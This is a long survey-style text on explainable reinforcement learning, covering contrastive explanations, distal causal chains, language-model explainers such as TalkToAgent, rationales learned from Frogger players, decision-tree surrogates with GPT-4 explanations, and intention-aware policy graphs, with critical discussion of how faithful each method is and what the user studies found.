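To answer the contrastive question, the algorithm finds the choice in the tree where the action and the foil diverge, and leaves out everything above it. Whichever card the agent fetched, it would have wanted kitchen coffee and Ann would have been out, so neither fact explains why it fetched one card rather than the other. If the question doesn't include a foil, the algorithm combines the answers for every foil the tree allows.

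From the two remaining parts, a reader can predict that the agent will borrow a colleague's card if it loses its own, but not when it would go to the shop. The full explanation covers more of the policy and includes the fact that Ann was out, but a reader still cannot tell whether the agent would have gone to her office if she had been in. The preferences it cites may also not be real, because an agent that picked at random among the available branches would still get an explanation that cites preferences.

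#### Shorter explanations and what people made of them

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes to test how much shorter contrastive explanations are in general than full ones, comparing the two for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about 10 parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference in length was greatest for the longest full explanations.

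Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff discarded 57 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks or inconsistent answers, leaving 104.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But participants who got no explanation had medians of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and their trust did not differ significantly from either other group's. In two of the six scenarios, people with a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. Participants said they preferred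 the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in another two, with no clear preference in the rest.

So there was no clear benefit from having an explanation at all. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust. The study measured trust and people's own sense of understanding, but did not ask them to predict what the robot or drone would do next. The explanations may have helped with such predictions even if people did not like them.

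However, the wording of the explanations suggests that participants could learn little from them. The supplement to Winikoff's paper shows that in all three pancake scenarios, the contrastive explanation only repeated a fact participants had just read. They read that the robot had a spatula, and then that it had flipped the pancake with the spatula because "I have a spatula". The algorithm's foil was tossing the pancake, which many participants had probably not considered. Participants preferred the full explanation, which at least mentioned that the first side was ready. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

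The last two drone scenarios also appear to contain a mistake. The drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations cite a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive versions do not mention this task, so the mistake may account for some of the difference in trust.

### Causal chains

People often explain an action by what it will make possible. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* analysed the concepts in 240 explanations from 30 people who had watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. Actions and features of the game, such as the number of buildings, came up most often, followed by references to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". However, the participants had just predicted the agent's next action on the same page,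 which may have made them think more about the future.

Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain: A enables B, and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that later freezes, and someone slips on the ice. The method in *Distal Explanations* constructs such chains for agents that learn from rewards. It has three components:

- A small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, imitates the agent's recorded choices. It supplies the facts that led to an action.
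- A neural network predicts the later action that depends most on the current one. This is the "distal" action.
- A graph of cause and effect in the game links the actions to the rewards. The researchers drew it by hand.

The explanation uses only facts from the decision tree that also appear on the relevant path through the graph. If someone asks why the agent is training marines instead of building barracks, the answer is roughly that the agent has fewer units than the optimal 18, and that more marines will let it attack, which serves the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

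The researchers tested these explanations on 90 people in three scenarios. Each participant saw one scenario without explanations, one with ordinary causal explanations, which leave out the distal action, and one with distal explanations. They then answered four questions about new clips from each scenario. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
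|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38 | 50 or 53 (the paper gives both) | 60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Build something together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the joint building task. In that task, the researchers asked participants what they themselves would do next to help, while in the other two they asked what the agent would do. Knowing what the agent is preparing for is probably most useful to someone who has to prepare for the same thing. When participants had to predict what the agent would do, the advantage of distal over causal explanations was too small to rely on.

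Causal chains can mislead by suggesting that the agent planned ahead. Building barracks makes it possible to train soldiers under the rules of the game, whatever led the agent to build them. These agents were "model-free", meaning that they had learned which actions lead to reward without explicitly learning how the game responds to them. The decision tree also copies the agent imperfectly, predicting its action correctly 97 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 68 per cent for a simulated two-legged walker. The researchers concede that drawing the graph by hand may not be feasible in a larger domain.

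### Expected outcomes and features

An explanation can also cite what will probably happen if the agent takes the action. For an agent that learned from rewards, the usual measure is the Q-value, which is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy from then on. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, break this total down by the kind of reward and by when it arrives:

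Q^π(*s*, *a*) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ,ₖ]

Here *r*ₜ,ₖ is the reward of kind *k* that arrives *t* steps from now, E is the average over possible futures, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The paper's agent controls two pumps that feed four connected tanks of water, and it earns its reward mainly by keeping the two lower tanks at their target levels. Each pump affects several tanks, so a level sometimes moves away from its target before it moves towards it. An operator who sees this may suspect a fault, but the breakdown of expected rewards can show that the loss is temporary or that another tank benefits. In the paper, γ is 0.9 and each step lasts 20 seconds, so a reward 200 seconds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

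Some other methods base explanations on an agent's own predictions of its future rewards. With either approach, a predicted outcome may be a side effect. A Search engineer that moves east may soon reach a victim in the next room, but it would have gone there even if the victim weren't there. A reader who thinks the engineer moved east to reach the victim will predict wrongly when the next victim is behind rubble in a room it has already explored.

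Feature-based explanations rank parts of the situation by how much they influenced the action. Kim, Chen and colleagues use DeepSHAP, which works back through the agent's neural network and scores each variable's contribution. In the tank system, the first pump responded most to the error in the second tank, and the second pump to the error in the first. This could help an operator looking for a faulty sensor, but the operator still has to work out why the pumps respond this way. The scores are also relative to an average situation, so a variable at its average value scores zero even if the agent would react strongly to a change in it.

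#### Matching the style to the question

TalkToAgent is for people who do not know which of these tools they need. Its five language-model agents all run by default on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. A coordinator reads the user's question and chooses among feature importance, expected outcomes and comparisons with an alternative. An explainer then turns the resulting charts into a short text. The other three agents write, check and debug any code the question requires.

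For comparisons, the system simulates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A user can propose a particular action ("What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?"), a different manner of acting, such as a more cautious one, or an entirely new policy. Kim, Chen and colleagues call these counterfactuals, although they change the action and leave the situation as it was. To make the agent more cautious or more aggressive, the system adjusts each action:

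*a*′ₜ = *a*′ₜ₋₁ + α(*a*ₜ − *a*′ₜ₋₁)

In this formula, *a*ₜ is the agent's original action and *a*′ₜ is the adjusted one. If the last adjusted voltage was 2 and the agent would now choose 4, α = 0.3 gives a cautious 2.6 and α = 1.5 an aggressive 5. In one example, the system reversed the agent's control movements, which stopped the level in one tank from first moving the wrong way but worsened the same problem in another tank and made overall control worse. The comparison justifies the agent's choice but does not establish that the agent weighed the two options.

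Kim, Chen and colleagues put together 90 questions and measured how often the coordinator chose the right kind of tool. GPT-4.1 was right 97.5 per cent of the time with a few examples in its instructions and 96.6 per cent without. The smallest model they tried was right 88.7 per cent of the time with examples and 85.0 per cent without. They also had the system write code for 10 alternative policies, and it failed less often with the debugger than without.

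These tests show that the system can usually pick a suitable tool and run it, but there is little evidence on whether its explanations are true or useful. Kim, Chen and colleagues did their own judging of the explanations, for one simulated system, and report no study with users. The explainer also receives a description of the tanks along with the charts, and has instructions to relate the results to that description. A convincing account of how the tanks interact may therefore draw mostly on the description and contain little about the agent.

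### What a black box rules out

Several of these methods need access that an outside observer does not have. Winikoff's algorithm reads goals and preferences from the agent's program. DeepSHAP needs the neural network. TalkToAgent needs the network, the reward function's code and a simulator to break down expected rewards.

An observer who can rerun the agent can replace some of this with experiments that change one fact in the situation. The results can support either a feature-based or a contrastive explanation. *Distal Explanations* mentions a method by Struckmeier and colleagues that similarly samples a black-box policy to find which parts of the situation are relevant. To find expected outcomes, the observer can let the agent continue and record what happens, but cannot tell which results its developers rewarded.

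Causal chains are the easiest explanations to produce without access to the agent. The decision tree and the action predictor need little more than recorded situations and actions, and the graph describes the game, which an observer can study separately. Old recordings can therefore be enough if they are extensive. Goals are harder to cite because the observer has to infer them from behaviour. Methods for inferring them include intention-aware policy graphs, which add likely goals to a map of an agent's observed behaviour, and AXIS, in which a language model queries a simulator.

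### Whether there are any goals to cite

A goal can seem like the natural explanation of an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no goals. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller takes this as a sign that people will want explanations of AI systems in the same terms.

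People's judgements about intention also depend on what they think of the result. Miller describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit and does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of people thought he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent thought he had helped intentionally, although his attitude was the same. An investigator who asks whether a financial assistant "meant" to cheat its clients may be influenced by the harm in the same way.

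The usual reply is that a goal, like the engineer's "curiosity" about unseen rooms, can predict behaviour without being in the program. Miller notes that beliefs and desires may not cause human behaviour either, but people use them successfully to predict one another. Miller writes that everyday psychology "describes how we think we think". The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances people take towards an object: they can treat it as a physical thing, as something with a design, or as something with intentions, which is the intentional stance. On this view, taking the intentional stance towards the engineer is justified to the extent that it predicts what the engineer does.

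This is a reasonable standard, but it requires testing the goal in situations other than the ones that suggested it. For example, we could put a wall across the engineer's path. If the engineer finds another way into the room, "it wants to see the room" is the better explanation, because "it walks this route" would not have predicted the detour. If the engineer stops at the wall, the description of the route was better.

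Even a goal that predicts well may rest on the same evidence as a plainer description. Kim, Chen and colleagues class the method of Zhang and colleagues as feature-based because it starts from the parts of the situation that decided the action, but "It is heading for an unexplored room" still sounds like a reason. The wording matters because readers draw further conclusions from a goal. Someone who hears that the engineer wants to save the victims will expect it to stop exploring when it finds one under rubble, but a Search engineer never stops exploring at that point.

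## Rationales learned from people explaining their own play

People readily explain their moves in a game, so one way to explain an agent's actions is to collect and reuse those explanations. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues developed this method in the late 2010s, before language models could write such explanations unaided. They called the results rationales, which justify an action as a person might, whether or not they reflect how the agent decided.

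Their test case was Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river, hopping from log to log. They used tabular Q-learning, which builds a table of Q-values, to train a program to play it. People pick up Frogger quickly, but they can't tell from a table of numbers why the program made a jump.

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) presented the first version in *Rationalization*. They had 12 people think aloud while playing, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that generates a sentence for any situation and move, and trained a neural network on the sentences. On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule 78, 69 and 80 per cent of the time, against 17 to 20 per cent for always using the map's most common rule. These scores measure how well the network learned the grammar,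 which came from human players and contained nothing about how the game-playing program chose its moves.

### Collecting the explanations

The second version, described by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), did not use the grammar. The researchers recruited 60 people online to play a modified Frogger. After each move, the game paused for 10 seconds and turned on the microphone, and the player explained the move aloud. Speech recognition software transcribed the explanation, which the player could correct immediately. When players repeated a move for the same reason, they could press a button to reuse their last explanation. After the game, they stepped through a replay and corrected their explanations again. A session took about 36 minutes. The researchers collected over 2,000 samples, each pairing a situation and a move with an explanation.

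They then treated explanation as a translation problem. An encoder network reads the board as a string of symbols, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives. A decoder network then writes a sentence word by word, giving more weight to some parts of the input than to others. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a workshop paper on the same system by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, gives the system's size as 261 input symbols and a vocabulary of 1,104 output words. Together, the networks learn *p*(*e* | *s*, *a*), the probability that a player would give explanation *e* for action *a* in situation *s*.

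Once trained, the network can take a board and any player's move, including an artificial player's, and write a first-person reason for it in the style of the people in the corpus.

### Two views of the board

Ehsan and colleagues trained the network in two configurations. The focused-view network received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog, which is as much as the Q-learning program needed to play well. The complete-view network received the whole board. During its training, each square had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a dummy value, to discourage the network from relying on chance patterns. The two networks gave different reasons for the same moves, paraphrased here:

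| Move | Focused-view | Complete-view |
|---|---|---|
| Right | There were cars to the left and in front, so I had to avoid them. | I wanted to be nearer the centre, to have more time to react to a car from either side. |
| Up | The path ahead was clear. | I moved up one spot after making sure the truck wouldn't hit me. |
| Left | I can jump onto the next log. | The logs at the top may not reach me in time, and I'll jump off if this one drifts to the edge of the screen. |
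| Down | I had to move back so as not to fall off. | The middle log wasn't going to come in time, and I need all three logs to line up. |

Focused-view rationales tended to be short and about immediate obstacles, while complete-view rationales were longer and dealt with what lay further ahead. The originals are rougher than these paraphrases. Two complete-view examples call a log a "law", presumably because the speech recognition software misheard the players.

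### What people thought of the rationales

To test the rationales, Ehsan and colleagues showed 128 people five videos, each of a single move. Three rationales accompanied each video. One came from the network, one was a random sentence from the corpus, and one was the corpus sentence that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. Half the participants saw focused-view rationales and the other half saw complete-view ones. They rated every rationale on a five-point scale for four qualities:

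- **Confidence:** it makes me confident that the character can do its task.
- **Human-likeness:** it looks as if a human made it.
- **Adequate justification:** it adequately justifies the action.
- **Understandability:** it helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Participants rated both networks' rationales above the random sentences on all four measures, with an estimated effect of 1.90 on the five-point scale. The hand-picked sentences scored higher still. Complete-view rationales came closer to the hand-picked sentences than focused-view rationales did, partly because participants rated the hand-picked sentences lower when they appeared beside complete-view rationales. Participants were probably rating the three sentences relative to one another. Ehsan and colleagues also caution in their workshop paper that nobody in this study compared the two configurations directly.

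A second study did compare the two styles, using the same rationales and 65 new participants. When asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 chose complete-view and 15 chose focused-view. More participants also chose complete-view for a companion robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) and for one that had done something unexpected but not wrong (45 to 18). People liked the longer complete-view rationales because they seemed to show planning and awareness of the whole board. A few preferred the shorter focused-view ones because they thought faults would be easier to find one step at a time.

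This preference is awkward for anyone who wants faithful rationales. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a later account of the project, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write that the focused view accurately reflects what the agent considers, and that they expected the complete view to use information the agent does not consider. So if the program controlling the frog receives only a 7-by-7 grid of squares as input, participants preferred the style more likely to cite things outside that grid.

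Neither 2019 study tested this, though, because the moves in the videos came from human players, who could see the whole board. One participant complained that some of the focused-view network's rationales mentioned objects that were not there. This is probably because players in the corpus talked about logs and cars outside the 7-by-7 block, so the network learned to mention things missing from its input.

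### Why the same move gets the same rationale

The networks receive the board and the move, but not the policy that chose the move. Suppose two frogs are on the same square, with cars to the left and in front, and both move right. One is a car-dodger, which goes straight up unless a car is in the way. The other is a centre-seeker, which always heads for the middle of the board before going up. The focused-view network receives the same input for both frogs, so it explains both moves as avoiding cars. The complete-view network might explain both as heading for the centre. Each network would be right about one frog and wrong about the other. More training data would not help, because the difference between the frogs is not in the input. An observer who can rerun the frogs could find the difference by removing the cars, since the car-dodger would then go up and the centre-seeker would still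 go right.

In symbols, once the situation and action are fixed, the policy π makes no difference to the sentence:

*p*(*e* | *s*, *a*, π) = *p*(*e* | *s*, *a*), and therefore *I*(π; *e* | *s*, *a*) = 0

Here *I* is the mutual information between the policy and the sentence, for a reader who already knows the situation and the action. It is zero bits, compared with 0.40 bits in the earlier example of the Search and Rescue engineers. Over a whole game, the car-dodger and the centre-seeker will receive different rationales, but only because they make different moves. Anyone watching can already see those moves, so the rationales don't help them tell the frogs apart. A generator that sees only the situation and the action therefore cannot be discriminative.

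Such a rationale can still inform some readers. Someone new to Frogger might learn from it that logs drift off the screen, or notice a truck they had missed. They would also learn how people usually play, which helps them predict an agent that plays like a person. The same sentences would mislead them about an agent with an unusual strategy, and they couldn't tell this from the wording.

Beating a random sentence is therefore weak evidence. A sentence drawn at random from the corpus usually belongs to some other situation, and may mention a log while the frog is still on the road. A network can beat it just by mentioning the right objects and a sensible purpose. To test whether the network has learned anything about the agent, the rival sentence would have to fit the scene equally well but be wrong about the policy, such as the reason about the centre given for an agent that is dodging cars.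 The hand-picked sentences do not provide this test either, because the researchers chose them for how well they suited the move. The understandability rating records only whether people felt they understood, and people can feel this without being able to predict the agent well.

In the 2017 paper's study of human preferences, Ehsan and colleagues showed 53 people three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava, a reskinned version of Frogger. One robot gave rationales, one announced its actions ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical utilities. Participants were most satisfied with the rationales and least satisfied with the numbers, and one said that the rationales let them get into the robot's mind. They had good reason to prefer a justification to a description of the action, but all three robots made identical moves, so the rankings can only reflect the style of explanation.

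### The case for rationales

Ehsan and colleagues did not claim that rationales are faithful. Their workshop paper states that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process". Their defence is that people do not always know why they acted either. When pressed, people come up with something plausible, and listeners accept it as giving some insight into the speaker. Ehsan and colleagues add three practical advantages:

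- **Accessibility:** a non-expert can understand a rationale without knowing how the agent works.
- **Speed:** the method gives up accuracy about the agent's decisions in return for an immediate answer, which suits a person working alongside a robot.
- **Rapport:** people may be more satisfied with an agent that communicates like a human, and more confident and willing to use it.

They recommend adding other methods where someone needs a deeper or more accurate explanation.

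A player who explains a jump has just made it and probably remembers something of what they were trying to do. The network lacks that connection when it attaches a similar sentence to a program's jump, which weakens the comparison with people. The advantages are more persuasive for a companion character in a game, where a believable reason may be all the player wants, than for a robot whose operator has to decide whether to step in.

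Accessibility is the best supported of the three, because participants found the sentences easy to relate to. The evidence on rapport is mixed. One participant in the 2017 study said the robot felt like "a friend rather than a robot". But *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared a robot that explained its moves in a board game with one that only announced them. People found the explaining robot more human-like, but no more competent, intelligent or likeable.

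Rapport can also do harm by leading people to trust an agent too much. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) warn that explanations can have this effect even when nobody intends to deceive. They describe another study with the same three kinds of robot, in which people with and without a background in AI took the unlabelled numbers as a sign of intelligence, some of them because they could not understand the numbers. The 2017 paper had proposed a useful check, adding more and more errors to the rationales to see when people's confidence drops. If it hardly drops, confidence is a poor guide to whether a rationale is true.

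### What later work kept and dropped

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, kept the translation network but changed what it explained and how it was tested. They objected that rationales learned from non-experts' words could not distinguish robot errors that look the same to an onlooker. For example, a robot that fails to pick up a carton of milk may be unable to reach it, or its software may have misjudged where the carton ends and the table begins.

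Das and colleagues first wrote explanations by hand for a simulated kitchen robot's failures, varying what they included. The most useful explanations gave the last successful step, the step that failed and the reason it failed. For example, one might say that the robot had finished scanning but could not find the object because it was hidden from view. They then extended the network to write such explanations from the robot's state, and these worked as well as the handwritten ones, even in an office that was new to the network. They measured success by whether non-experts could identify the failure and choose a solution, which is a better test of an explanation's value than a rating. But the method needs data from inside the robot, and it explains only why a step failed, not why the robot chose it.

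Later work has also shown that fluent rationales do not require thousands of recorded explanations. GPT-4 wrote them for the search-and-rescue engineers without a corpus of people playing the task. In research on training language models to reason, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) report in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that, on two tasks with a regular pattern of reasoning, model-written rationales were about as useful for training as a human-written set ten times larger. People still had to supply the pattern. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no human labels and generates sentences about the task and the agent's actions from the simulator's internal state. It uses these sentences to help train agents, not to explain the agents' behaviour to people.

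A human corpus is still useful for studying how people explain their own play, but developers no longer need one to generate a sentence that suits the scene. Replacing the translation network with a language model does not remove the older method's main limitation, though. A language model that receives only the situation and the action still has to give the same reasons for the car-dodger and the centre-seeker. To do better, it needs evidence of what the agent does in other situations. Zhang and colleagues supplied such evidence by giving the language model a readable model fitted to the agent's choices.

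## Explanations built on a fitted copy or a simulator of the agent

A surrogate model is a readable model that stands in for an agent. Zhang and colleagues use a decision tree as the surrogate. When someone asks about an action, their software finds the rules in the tree that lead to that action, and a language model puts those rules into words.

Other methods count the agent's recorded moves or run a simulation of it. All of them explain a stand-in for the agent, so the explanations can only be as good as the stand-in's match to the agent.

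### Fitting a tree to the engineer's choices

The simplest way to build the tree is to record what the agent does in each situation and fit a tree that picks the same actions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, the first version of the method.

A tree built this way can go badly wrong outside the recordings. If it picked the wrong action 5 per cent of the time, it would control the engineer for 20 steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). One mistake can take the engineer somewhere the original agent never goes. The recordings contain no examples of what to do there, so the tree makes more mistakes. This matters even if the tree is used only for explanations, because they also have to hold outside the recordings.

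The later versions therefore use DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which works as follows:

1. Record the agent's runs and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree control the engineer, and note the situations it gets into.
3. Find out what the original agent would do in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree and repeat.

In symbols, the fitted tree π̂ is the one that disagrees least with the agent:

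π̂ = arg min E[ℒ(*s*, *a*, π)], over all π in Π

Here Π is the set of trees the researchers allow, *a* is the agent's action in situation *s*, and ℒ is the penalty for a tree that chooses a different action. With DAgger, the average E covers situations from the tree's runs as well as the agent's. Step 3 requires rerunning the agent, so someone with only old recordings can use only the first version.

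### What the language model receives

Each question in the tree is about one fact, such as whether a particular room contains rubble. Zhang and colleagues use the term "decision path" for the series of answers that leads to an action, and their software turns this path into a list of plain sentences.

The prompt has four parts: the rules of the game, a note on how to read the list, three worked examples by a human expert, and the list itself with the action to explain. For a Search engineer and a Rescue engineer at (1, 0), only the list differs. The facts in this table are simplified illustrations:

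| Part of the prompt | Search engineer | Rescue engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | same | same |
| Note on reading the list | same | same |
| Worked examples | same | same |
| Decision path | Room (0, 0) has been explored. Room (2, 0) has not been explored. | Room (0, 0) doesn't contain rubble. Room (2, 1) contains rubble. |
| Action | The engineer moves east. | The engineer moves east. |

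Apart from chance variation, any difference between the two explanations must come from the path, which the Frogger network of Ehsan and colleagues did not take as input.

The language model can also draw inferences from what the Search engineer's path leaves out. If the path lists only which rooms the engineer has explored, the model can infer that the engineer is ignoring visible rubble. The prompt encourages the model to consider that the agent may not be choosing well, and to explain the network's policy instead of inventing its own reasons. The prompt also corrects some of GPT-4's assumptions about the game. For example, GPT-4 tended to assume that rubble blocks the way, which it does not in this game.

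Real paths are longer and harder to read. One that Zhang and colleagues print in full has 32 facts, of which 18 only name rooms that the engineer or the medic is not in, 11 concern rubble, and one concerns exploration. According to the expert, the engineer is heading for a room with rubble in it, but the paper labels this as an example of the Search policy. Either the label is a mistake or the expert, who did not know the policy, misread the path. If the expert misread it, the prompt included that error as an example for the language model to follow.

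### How accurate the explanations were

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. The first contained the path, the second replaced the path with a sample of the agent's recorded situations and actions, and the third contained only the current situation and action.

The researchers first had GPT-4o rank the explanations. The test covered four language models and three games: search and rescue, Pac-Man, and BabyAI, in which an agent has to reach a red ball among other objects. In each setting, GPT-4o compared 100 sets of three explanations against a correct one, which the researchers' software had generated from the agent's program.

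Path-based explanations usually ranked first. For the Search policy, GPT-4's path-based explanations were ranked best at identifying the strategy in 52 per cent of cases, and those from Starling, a small open model, in 77 per cent. Random ranking would give 33 per cent. Pac-Man was an exception. There, GPT-4's explanations from the current situation alone ranked first for correctness in 40 per cent of cases, against 32 per cent for the path-based ones, although Zhang and colleagues write that path-based explanations ranked highest in every game and with every model.

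A human expert then checked GPT-4's explanations of the search-and-rescue agents by hand. The expert looked at three kinds of situation. In long-term situations, the agent was on its way to a goal that it would not reach in the next step. In short-term situations, it was about to reach its goal. In ambiguous situations, the current move fitted both Search and Rescue, but the next move would differ. These are the percentages of explanations that identified the right strategy:

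| Policy and situation | Path | Recorded sample | Current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Rescue, short-term | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, long-term | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Search, short-term | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 80 | 5 | 0 |

The path made the most difference when the agent behaved in a way GPT-4 did not predict. Without the path, GPT-4 defaulted to Rescue for agents on a fixed route and for Search agents in ambiguous situations.

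Each figure for Search and Rescue comes from only 20 cases, half of them about the medic. The 90 per cent for ambiguous Search situations means that 18 of 20 explanations were correct, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. That is still far above the result of 0 out of 20, for which the true rate is probably below 17 per cent. But the difference between 70 and 75 per cent in the first row is a single explanation.

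The path-based explanations also identified the engineer's strategy more often than its destination. In the ambiguous Search situations, they gave the right kind of goal, such as an unexplored room, in 80 per cent of cases, but the right room in only 35 per cent.

The comparison favours the path in one respect, because the path was given in English sentences while the other prompts showed each situation as rows of ones and zeros. A full description in English took about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the models of 2023 could not process much text at once. In the first version of the method, the prompt had room for only five recorded situations. Current models can process hundreds of situations in plain English, and might work out the Search policy from those without a tree.

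#### Predicting the next move

GPT-4 then predicted the agent's next action from the explanation it had just written. With the path, it was right 80 to 95 per cent of the time in every kind of Search and Rescue situation except when Rescue agents were about to reach their goal. In that situation it was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent with the recorded sample and 65 per cent with only the current situation.

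Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path including only the facts that lead to the current action. If the engineer is removing rubble from the room it is in, the path may establish little more than that the room contains rubble. Once the rubble is gone, the next move depends on the other rooms, which the explanation does not mention. The researchers suggest adding the whole current situation to the prompt, but they did not test this.

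Explanations of the Fixed policy had a similar weakness. When given the path, GPT-4 usually identified that the agent followed a set route, but it predicted the next step correctly only 40 per cent of the time. When given the recorded sample, it predicted 65 per cent correctly without ever giving the right reason. It had detected that the agent moved north and south, and could also infer that an agent in the top row had to turn back. Correct predictions therefore do not prove that an explanation is correct.

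#### False statements

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports how often explanations contained hallucinations, meaning false facts or faulty reasoning. Depending on the policy and situation, 0 to 15 per cent of path-based explanations contained one, compared with 12 to 60 per cent of those based only on the current situation.

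The recorded sample sometimes increased hallucinations. For the Fixed policy, 57 per cent of explanations that used it contained a hallucination, against 30 per cent of those based on the current situation alone. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more cautious when it had no evidence about the agent's behaviour. It made fewer false statements but described the agent's strategy less accurately.

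Hallucination rates did not correlate with how well GPT-4 predicted the next action. An explanation can convey that the engineer is exploring even if it gets a detail of the map wrong, and accurate details do not guarantee that it conveys the strategy.

### Counting what the agent does

A policy graph records both which facts lead to an action and what the action leads to, whereas a decision tree shows only the first. Hayes and Shah introduced policy graphs in 2017, in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) describe and extend the approach in *Intention-aware policy graphs*.

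To build a policy graph, someone chooses true-or-false statements that describe a situation, such as "the engineer can see rubble". Software sorts the recorded situations by which statements are true. For each combination of true statements, it counts how often each action and next combination followed. The counts give an estimate of P(*s*′, *a* | *s*), the probability that the agent in situation *s* takes action *a* and ends up in *s*′.

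Hayes and Shah used these counts to answer three kinds of question: when the robot does something, why it did not do what the user expected, and what it will do under some condition. The answers came from the statements, so people could read them without a language model. But the answers covered only immediate circumstances. A graph could show that a robot picks up an onion when its hands are empty, but not that it is making soup.

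#### Adding goals

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals to the graph. They test the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it.

A person first proposes what the agent might want. Each proposed desire *d* pairs a set of situations with the action that would fulfil the desire there. For a desire to cook, for example, the cook must hold an onion and face a pot that already contains one, and the action is to put the onion in. The graph then shows how often the agent gets into such a situation and how often it takes the action. If it never does, the person has probably guessed wrong. In one kitchen, an agent trained by reinforcement learning never delivered soup, though it often fulfilled the other two proposed desires. Another agent was never in a position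 to fulfil any of the three in that kitchen, so the method could not explain its behaviour there.

Most of the time, a cook is not about to fulfil any desire. To explain the steps in between, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire from where it is now:

*I*_d(*s*) = Σ P(*p*) × P(*a*_d | last situation in *p*)

The sum runs over every route *p* from situation *s* to one where the agent could fulfil the desire, and *a*_d is the action that fulfils it. Suppose a cook with an onion goes to the pot 70 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves for good. Once at the pot, it puts the onion in 90 per cent of the time. The probability that it will fulfil its desire to cook is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

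The user sets a commitment threshold, which is the lowest probability that counts as an intention. At a threshold of 0.5, the explanation would be that the cook intends to cook. At 0.7, it would not include any intention. The graph can then answer three kinds of question:

- **What** does the agent intend to do? The answer lists every desire above the threshold.
- **How** will it do it? The answer is a series of actions that leads to the desire.
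- **Why** did it take this action? The answer names a desire that the action brings closer or may make more likely.

#### Readable or reliable

Lowering the threshold lets the method explain more of the agent's behaviour but makes the stated intentions less reliable. In the example, a reader told that the cook intends to cook will be misled 37 per cent of the time.

Choosing the statements involves a similar compromise, because adding more gives explanations a richer vocabulary but leaves fewer recorded examples of each combination. Ten true-or-false statements allow up to 1,024 combinations, while 20 allow more than a million. If the agent has been in a combination only twice, any probability estimated from its behaviour there is unreliable.

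A graph with too few statements treats different situations as the same. For example, if a graph of the Search engineer has a statement about visible rubble but none about unexplored rooms, the engineer will seem to clear rubble sometimes and walk past it at other times for no reason. The formula for intentions would carry that error forward, because it assumes that the agent's next move depends only on the statements in the graph.

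Unlike DAgger, a policy graph needs only recordings of the agent, so it is one of the few methods here that suit an observer who cannot rerun anything. But someone has to think of the right desires and statements. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend looking at the parts of the graph where no intention applies, proposing new desires for them and trying again.

### Asking a simulator what would have happened

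Users of Zhang and colleagues' system can ask follow-up questions, such as what the medic would have done if there had been a victim in the next room. But the language model answers from the same path and its earlier explanation. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) present AXIS, a system that runs the changed situation in a simulator instead, and test it on simulated cars.

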